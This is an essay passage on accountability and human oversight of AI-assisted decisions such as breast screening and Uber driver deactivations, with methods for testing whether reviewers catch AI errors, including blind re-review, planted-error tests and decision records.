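Many people would say the professional who signs off on a decision is responsible for it, because she has the training, saw the case, and could have refused to sign. If doctors could blame the software, they would have less reason to look carefully, and a patient with a complaint might find that nobody had really made the decision. Gitau argues that the clinical expert should keep both authority over the decision and accountability for it. In a survey by Khullar, Casalino and colleagues (2021), *Public vs Physician Views of Liability for Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, 66 per cent of the public and 57 per cent of physicians thought the physician should be liable for an error in AI-assisted care.

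This argument depends on the professional having had a real chance to catch the error. Gitau concedes that time pressure reduces that chance, as does the loss of skill that comes from handing routine cases to AI. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human can absorb the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

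One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light went out when the system signaled a valve to close, so the operators thought the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Early accounts blamed the operators, although the panel had no direct indicator of the valve's position. A radiologist who sees the word "clear" with no sign that the AI failed to process half the images would be in a similar situation.

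Defenders of professional responsibility can reply that some operators are careless, and that "crumple zone" could become an excuse for them. The term also fits employed doctors imperfectly because their hospital pays the damages, though it describes well what happens to their reputations and careers.

One argument for holding the organisation responsible is that it controls the conditions of the review: the hospital chose the AI, decided how many minutes each reader gets, and can change both for every future patient. It can also insure itself and pay compensation, which matters more to Ruth than whether anyone feels remorse. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, points out that EU data protection law already makes the organisation accountable and treats its reviewers as acting on its behalf. Levitina wants organisations to set standards for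 reviewers' competence and check their performance, instead of assuming that having a human involved is a sufficient safeguard.

Ben Green makes a more radical criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to catch errors that, on the evidence, they often miss. In his view, the policies also make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, since an agency can answer criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame that human. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the agency can get democratic approval.

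One reply is that imperfect oversight can still be better than none, and the London panels spared many healthy women a recall. Green's evidence comes largely from government, where people have often overseen predictions about crime or welfare fraud, and radiologists may do better because they can examine the image for themselves. The EU also requires high-risk systems to meet standards of accuracy and data quality, so human oversight isn't their only safeguard. But none of this addresses Green's point about the order of events, because a hospital that buys the AI before looking for evidence about its reviewers will find it very hard to give up the AI.

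The remaining position is that each party should be responsible for what it could actually have known and changed. A 2018 crash in Arizona shows the appeal of this. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention and the company's poor safety procedures and failure to supervise drivers. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A judgment based on control would have held the driver responsible for her inattention and Uber responsible for its procedures and supervision.

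If responsibility follows control, Ruth could spend years waiting while the hospital and the provider argue about who had control, because this is hard to establish afterwards. Companies might also avoid responsibility by giving up control on paper. Both problems are smaller if the organisation compensates the patient promptly and control then determines who bears the final cost, who faces discipline and what has to change. This seems the best of the available arrangements, but it requires good records and a provider that is still in business when payment is due.

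### Ruth's missed cancer in three versions

Suppose Ruth lives in an EU country and the new directive covers the software. The AI clears her mammogram and two employed readers agree, so the case never goes to arbitration. Eighteen months later she finds a lump. She can show that earlier treatment would have spared her chemotherapy, and her losses come to €200,000.

**The provider hid a fault.** Four months before Ruth's appointment, the provider discovered that an update had made its system miss distortions in images from one make of X-ray machine, and it told nobody. In the table's terms, it failed to give the operator the explanation it owed, and it should pay for the injury. Ruth still has to show that the fault delayed her treatment. The provider could argue that the readers might have dismissed a correct flag, as the London panels sometimes did, but a faint distortion is much easier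 to see with a box around it.

The two readers are liable only if a competent person would have spotted the distortion. The hospital may share liability if the AI had suddenly begun to flag far fewer women and nobody looked into it. If a court put the hospital's share at a quarter, Ruth could still collect the full €200,000 from the provider, which could then try to recover €50,000 from the hospital under national law.

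**The readers had 20 seconds per case.** At that speed, a reader gets through 180 mammograms an hour instead of the 60 assumed earlier, and needs 56 hours instead of 167 for 10,000 women. This saves the hospital 111 hours per reader but makes the check much less likely to work. The hospital is mainly responsible, because the readers had the formal power to recall Ruth but too little time to use it well.

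A court might still find the reading negligent, because patients are entitled to a competent one. The hospital would pay either way, but what it should do next differs, because dismissing the reader would only give her successor the same 20 seconds. A reader in this position should tell her managers in writing that the pace is unsafe. She bears some of the blame if she kept quiet for a year, and so does the provider if it advertised 20 seconds as enough.

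**A reader ignored clear evidence.** Ruth mentioned a new dimple in her left breast at her appointment, and the radiographer wrote it down. The first reader had that note on her screen, a normal workload, and two minutes to read the image, which showed an obvious distortion. She saw that the AI had cleared the image and signed off without reading it herself. Automation bias may explain her decision, but it is a weak excuse because she had so much time and information.

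She is responsible for the failed check. Her hospital pays as her employer, should look at her other recent cases, and owes Ruth the explanation. The provider is probably not liable if its system misses cancers no more often than a user could reasonably expect. The second reader needs a separate assessment and may have done nothing wrong if the software showed the note only to the first reader. In that case, the hospital should ask why it set up the screens that way.

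### What a second signature changes

Each reviewer answers for their own check, and a second signature doesn't reduce the first reviewer's duty. A reviewer who skims because a colleague will look later is doing a bad check (the social loafing described earlier). But a junior reviewer who is unsure can sometimes meet the duty by asking for help. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, then asked a more senior doctor to check it. The senior doctor missed the mistake. The Court of Appeal held that the senior doctor was negligent but the junior was not.

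When two reviewers sign off on the same wrong decision, their agreement can also be evidence that the case was hard. Suppose that 20 per cent of cancers are faint, and that competent readers miss 60 per cent of the faint ones but only 5 per cent of the clear ones. If one reader misses a cancer, the chance that it was faint is 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.04), or 75 per cent. If a second reader independently misses it too, the chance rises to 0.072 ÷ (0.072 + 0.002), or about 97 per cent. The second miss makes it much more plausible that the first reader was competent and unlucky.

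This works only if the second reader judged the case independently. If she copied the first reader's answer, the chance stays at 75 per cent. Ruth's lawyers will therefore want to know what was on the second reader's screen and how long she spent on the image. The screening records described earlier would show both, but a name and the word "approved" would not show whether she gave a careful second opinion or just clicked a button.

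For Ruth, a second signature may only mean one more person to write to. When many people contribute to a decision, it becomes hard to say who is responsible for it, which the political scientist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. The operator can prevent the worst of this confusion by naming one person, before anything goes wrong, who must collect the reviewers' reasons and reply to Ruth. That might be the director of the screening service in a hospital, or the head of HR in Imran's company. That person needs access to the logs and enough seniority to get an answer from the provider.

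## Testing whether the review catches errors

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers whom it accused of fraud, and they took the company to court under EU data protection law. Uber told the Amsterdam District Court that its software only flagged suspected fraud, that a specialised team then investigated, and that two of the team's members had to agree before an account was closed. In 2021 the court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq.

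On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the drivers. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement by the group that brought the case, quotes the court's finding that the human role was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber nominally had two layers of review but could not prove that they had made any difference.

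### What Uber could not show

Uber never explained how its employees had influenced the three decisions or what qualifications and knowledge those employees had, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the ruling. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block before deciding.

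The fourth driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and that interview helped Uber's case more than the unanimity rule did. Because of it, the court found it plausible that a person had really made the decision.

The judges did not find that the two employees had been careless, and the employees may have studied every file. For each driver, a convincing record would have included the fraud signal, the other evidence each employee opened, what each concluded before hearing from the other, the driver's answer to the accusation, and why that answer failed to persuade them. Uber would also have needed figures for the whole team, most importantly how many fraud signals it had investigated and rejected, because outsiders cannot tell whether a team that never clears anyone is reviewing the signals at all.

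The court ordered Uber to explain which factors led to the decisions and how much weight they carried. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not done so for two drivers and set the penalties at €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply. In its statement *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the drivers' union ADCU said Uber had supplied more detail only about the human review.

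If Uber had proved that its reviewers did real work, it could also have withheld its algorithm's logic, because the court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this limit because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person decides.

A much larger fine followed in 2026 for different conduct. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber suspended or closed accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings with no human involved. Uber has appealed and denies ever automating permanent closures.

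### What the usual measures miss

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that reviewers reject or change. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 recommendations, each simply right or wrong, and override 200 of them, or 2 per cent. Very different reviews can produce that rate:

| Situation | AI errors | Overrides that were right | Errors caught | Errors left after review |
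|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, good reviewers | 200 | 200 | 100% | 0 |
| Poor AI, passive reviewers | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 800 |
| Good AI, poor reviewers | 200 | 20 | 10% | 360 |

In the last row, reviewers correct 20 errors but change 180 right answers to wrong ones, so the operator would make fewer errors without the reviewers. An operator can't tell which row describes its situation until it knows how often the AI is wrong and how many overrides were right.

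The same goes for high agreement with the AI. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. That is a good reason to ask whether the officers were using their own judgement, but careful officers would produce the same figure if the system were right 95 per cent of the time. A change in the override rate is more useful than its level. If overrides fall from 6 to 2 per cent in the months after launch and the software hasn't changed, reviewers have either learned to trust the AI or stopped checking its recommendations, and the operator should find out which.

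Time per case can show that a review didn't happen, because nobody reads a forty-page file in eight seconds, but it can't prove that one did. Short reviews can also be good, as when GEMINI's senior readers spotted a cancer within thirty seconds. The operator should look at the spread of times as well as the average, since an average of one minute could mean ten seconds on half the cases and nearly two minutes on the others.

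A high rate of agreement between reviewers can be misleading when most cases are unremarkable. If two reviewers each flag 5 per cent of cases at random, they still agree on 90.5 per cent, nearly always because both clear the case. If they each flag 5 per cent and agree on 93 per cent, each has flagged fewer than a third of the cases that the other flagged. If they can see each other's answers or the same AI output, even perfect agreement may only mean that they copied each other or the AI.

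The share of appeals upheld depends on who appeals, and it leaves out anyone who doesn't, including Ruth. If an employer turns down 1,000 people, ten appeal and four win, then 40 per cent of appeals succeed, but nobody knows why the other 990 didn't appeal. They may have had no case, or they may never have seen their figures. A low share isn't reassuring either, because the person hearing the appeals may side with the employer out of habit.

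The best of these measures is a blind re-review. The operator draws a random sample of finished cases, removes the AI's output and the reviewers' conclusions, and has a qualified person who is new to the case decide it again. It then compares the new decisions with those of the AI and the original reviewers. Suppose the AI was wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and the original reviewers corrected 20 of those errors but wrongly changed 10 recommendations that had been right. The reviewers caught 40 per cent of the AI's errors, and 40 of the 1,000 final decisions were wrong. The operator can then use its own error rate *e* and catch rate *c* in the formula for choosing layers.

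The new reviewer makes mistakes too. If they notice 70 per cent of the 40 wrong decisions and dispute 3 per cent of the 960 right ones, their disputes will include 28 real errors and about 29 false alarms. A panel therefore has to settle the disputes before anyone counts them as errors. The 12 wrong decisions that the new reviewer accepted go undetected, and those will tend to be the hard ones.

### Planting errors

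Real errors are rare and often discovered late, so an operator can also run a planted-error test. The operator slips cases with a wrong AI recommendation into the reviewers' normal work and counts how many they catch. It knows the right answers because it chose the cases.

If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60 per cent. But 50 is a small number, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 46 to 72 per cent. This comes from a standard formula, the Wilson interval, where *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number planted and *z* is 1.96:

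(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted errors, the interval narrows to between 53 and 67 per cent. To have a good chance of confirming that training had raised the catch rate from 60 to 70 per cent, the operator would need about 350 planted errors before the training and another 350 after it.

The result also depends on which errors the operator plants. Obvious errors inflate the score, so the planted errors should resemble the mistakes the AI makes. The test should include cases where the AI is right too, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors.

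Planted errors should be rare, too. In an experiment Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A test session full of errors would therefore overstate how well reviewers do on an ordinary day. Adding 50 planted errors to a batch of 10,000 mammograms makes them about one in 200 and adds about 50 minutes to each reader's work.

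Airports use a well-established version of this test called Threat Image Projection. According to the EDPS, the software inserts realistic but fictional threats into X-ray screening at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn immediately whether they spotted or missed one. The EDPS values the method because it keeps screeners alert when real threats almost never appear, so the test also serves as training.

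A hospital can't copy this directly, because a fictional tumour could end up in a real patient's file, as a false diabetes diagnosis did in London. The hospital should never alter a live record. It can copy a closed case, give it an invented name and number, and have the software block any resulting letter, referral or prescription. Reviewers learn that the case was a test as soon as they sign off on it. Someone outside the team keeps a list of the test cases and confirms every day that they are all out of the system. Emergency queues should have no test cases, because reviewing them would delay care for real patients.

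For readers like Ruth's, good test cases are old mammograms that the AI cleared but on which experts later agreed a cancer was visible. Promotion reviews are harder to test, because a manager would notice an invented employee. Imran's employer could instead give the second reviewers an invented file in which the software has divided eight months of work by twelve. If they all miss the error, the employer should check whether they had a leave record to compare the file with before blaming them.

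Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when. The operator should use the results to judge the team rather than individuals, because individual scores vary too much by chance. If each reviewer gets ten planted errors, one whose true catch rate is 60 per cent will catch four or fewer about one time in six.

The same test can measure how much a second layer adds. Suppose two blinded reviewers each catch 30 of the 50 errors, but the second catches only eight of the 20 that the first missed. If their misses were independent, the second would catch 12 of those 20 on average. Instead, both reviewers missed 12 of the 50 errors, or 24 per cent, which gives a correlation of about 0.33 by the earlier formula. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 cases, but it is much better than assuming that the reviewers are independent.

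### Why reviewers miss errors

If reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors, the operator still doesn't know why they missed the rest. The EDPS lists assumptions about human oversight that often prove false, and the operator can test several of them separately to look for the cause.

The review depends on reviewers knowing what to do. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers received scores estimating the risk of partner violence, but reportedly often lacked the training to interpret them. An operator can test reviewers' understanding by giving ten of them the same written case and asking whether they may override the AI and on what evidence. If they give several different answers, the problem is the operator's instructions.

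Reviewers must also be able to override the system in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. An operator should test the process by carrying out an override itself from start to finish. If approving takes one click and rejecting takes a form and a call to a supervisor, busy reviewers are more likely to approve.

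Reviewers may also be unable to do the job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that companies install automation because it does a task better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator can judge only whether the output seems acceptable. Lack of time makes this worse, and an organization can measure its effect by testing the same reviewers on a similar set of planted errors with no time limit. If their catch rate rises from 60 to 90 per cent, they need more time per case, and training would be a waste of money. If it stays at 60, they lack either the skill or the information.

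Reviewers may not want to find errors. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent out debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Planting errors in the notices would have revealed this quickly. More training would not have fixed the problem, because staff had reason to believe that their managers wanted speed.

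Explanations from the AI may not help reviewers catch its errors. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Their choices became significantly less accurate when the AI's advice was wrong and came with a simple, easily understood explanation. An operator that plans to add explanations can plant the same errors with and without them and compare how often reviewers catch the errors.

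### Decline over time

The EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when a system rarely fails in an obvious way, so a good result in the first month doesn't guarantee good results later. Reviewers may also catch fewer errors as they tire during a shift, which an operator can measure by comparing catch rates in the first and last hours.

The number of cases tends to rise because the AI makes each one less expensive to process. If a hospital has enough staff to spend a minute on each of 10,000 mammograms and 13,000 arrive, each one gets 46 seconds. The review weakens without anyone deciding to weaken it, so the operator should set a maximum number of cases per reviewer in advance and queue the rest.

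Loss of skill is harder to notice, because reviewers may still do well while the AI is helping them. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of four Polish centres by Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI that points out growths in the bowel, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. In the 648 colonoscopies done without it, the rate was 22.4 per cent, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

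If lost skill was the cause, doctors who had come to rely on the AI were missing growths they would once have found. But the study compared two periods and had no centres that went without AI throughout, so something else may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, replied that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and that the extra work could explain the drop. The results with AI are another reason to doubt that lost skill was the cause. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which is also below the original rate, although such tools usually raise it. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. The study doesn't prove that doctors lost skill, but it is a good reason to measure whether they do.

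If a clinic's readers record their own judgement before they see the AI's result, the clinic can check for loss of skill at no extra cost by tracking the accuracy of those first judgements from year to year. A fall in accuracy could reflect less skill or less effort, since the readers know that the AI's answer is coming. To separate the two, the clinic can occasionally have readers assess old cases with known outcomes, telling them beforehand that there will be no AI.

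### A minimum record for each decision

All of these measures need records, and Uber's case shows that an operator can't reconstruct those records afterwards. The software can fill in most of the entries below automatically.

| What to record | What it lets the operator check |
|---|---|
| The AI's version, its exact output, and when each reviewer saw it | Whether an update caused errors, and whether the review was really blinded |
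| The data available, including known gaps | Whether anyone could have caught the error |
| Each reviewer's name, role and relevant qualification | Whether the right person did the review |
| Each reviewer's first and final judgement, with times | Who changed their mind after seeing the AI's output or a colleague's opinion |
| The images or documents each reviewer opened | Whether they went beyond the AI's summary |
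| A reason that refers to evidence in this case | Whether they thought about it |
| What the affected person said, and who answered | Whether they had a hearing |
| The final decision, and any later correction or outcome | Whether the review was right |

The reason is the only entry that takes reviewers much effort. One sentence is enough, but "agree with AI" doesn't count. If hundreds of cases carry the same sentence, reviewers may not be considering each case individually, and the operator can notice this before checking any decisions. These records also amount to close surveillance of the reviewers, so the operator and reviewers should agree beforehand on who may see them and for what purpose.

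### When to retrain, add, remove or stop

The EDPS calls for standard ways to measure oversight. Until those exist, operators have to set their own thresholds, preferably before launch, when they have no bad results to defend. The figures below are a starting point for decisions that can seriously harm someone.

| Action | When |
|---|---|
| Retrain reviewers | They catch fewer than 70 of the last 100 planted errors, and more time doesn't help |
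| Add a layer | After retraining, a blind re-review of 500 decisions still confirms more than five serious errors |
| Remove a layer | It overturns more right decisions than wrong ones, or it catches at least 70 per cent of planted errors but finds no real ones in 3,000 cases |
| Stop using the AI | Decisions with the AI and its reviewers are worse than decisions without it, or a serious fault is affecting cases and reviewers can't see it, or the review isn't taking place |

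If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the result is inconclusive because the interval just includes the 70 per cent threshold. The operator should plant another 50. If reviewers catch 60 of the 100 in total, the interval is 50 to 69 per cent, and they are almost certainly below the threshold. Retraining should include real cases in which the AI failed, since the EDPS cites research showing that direct experience of failures can reduce automation bias. The test after retraining needs new cases.

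A reviewer added as a new layer should be blinded and, if possible, have information that the others lack. For Imran's employer, this might be someone with access to the payroll system. Breast screening needs a different threshold because cancer is rare among the women screened. A clinic can use the number of interval cancers per 1,000 women, but it will have to wait two or three years for the figure.

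**Removing a layer.** If a layer finds no errors, planting some can show whether it is failing or has nothing to find. If its reviewers catch 70 per cent of planted errors and find no real ones in 3,000 cases, the true error rate is probably below about 1 in 700. For a routine decision that an appeal can reverse, the operator could then review a random sample of cases instead of keeping the full layer. For missed cancers, a rate of 1 in 700 could still mean about 14 women in every 10,000, so the clinic would need far more cases before it dropped a reader. If the layer also misses most of the planted errors, the operator should repair it or replace it with one that works, because the risk it was meant to cover remains.

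**Stopping.** The operator compares results with and without the AI by having staff decide a random sample of cases the old way and asking a panel to judge both sets of decisions. It should not wait for this comparison before stopping the system if it discovers a fault like the bad update in the first version of Ruth's case. One named person should have the power to switch the system off that day without asking the buyer. The operator then has to re-review the decisions made since the system last passed a test, and tell the people whose results change.

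Switching off the AI is only possible if the staff can still do the work without it. A hospital that has cut its readers by half, or let them lose practice, may have to keep a faulty system running while it looks for replacements. Hospitals should therefore run one day a month without the AI and treat any backlog on that day as a warning.
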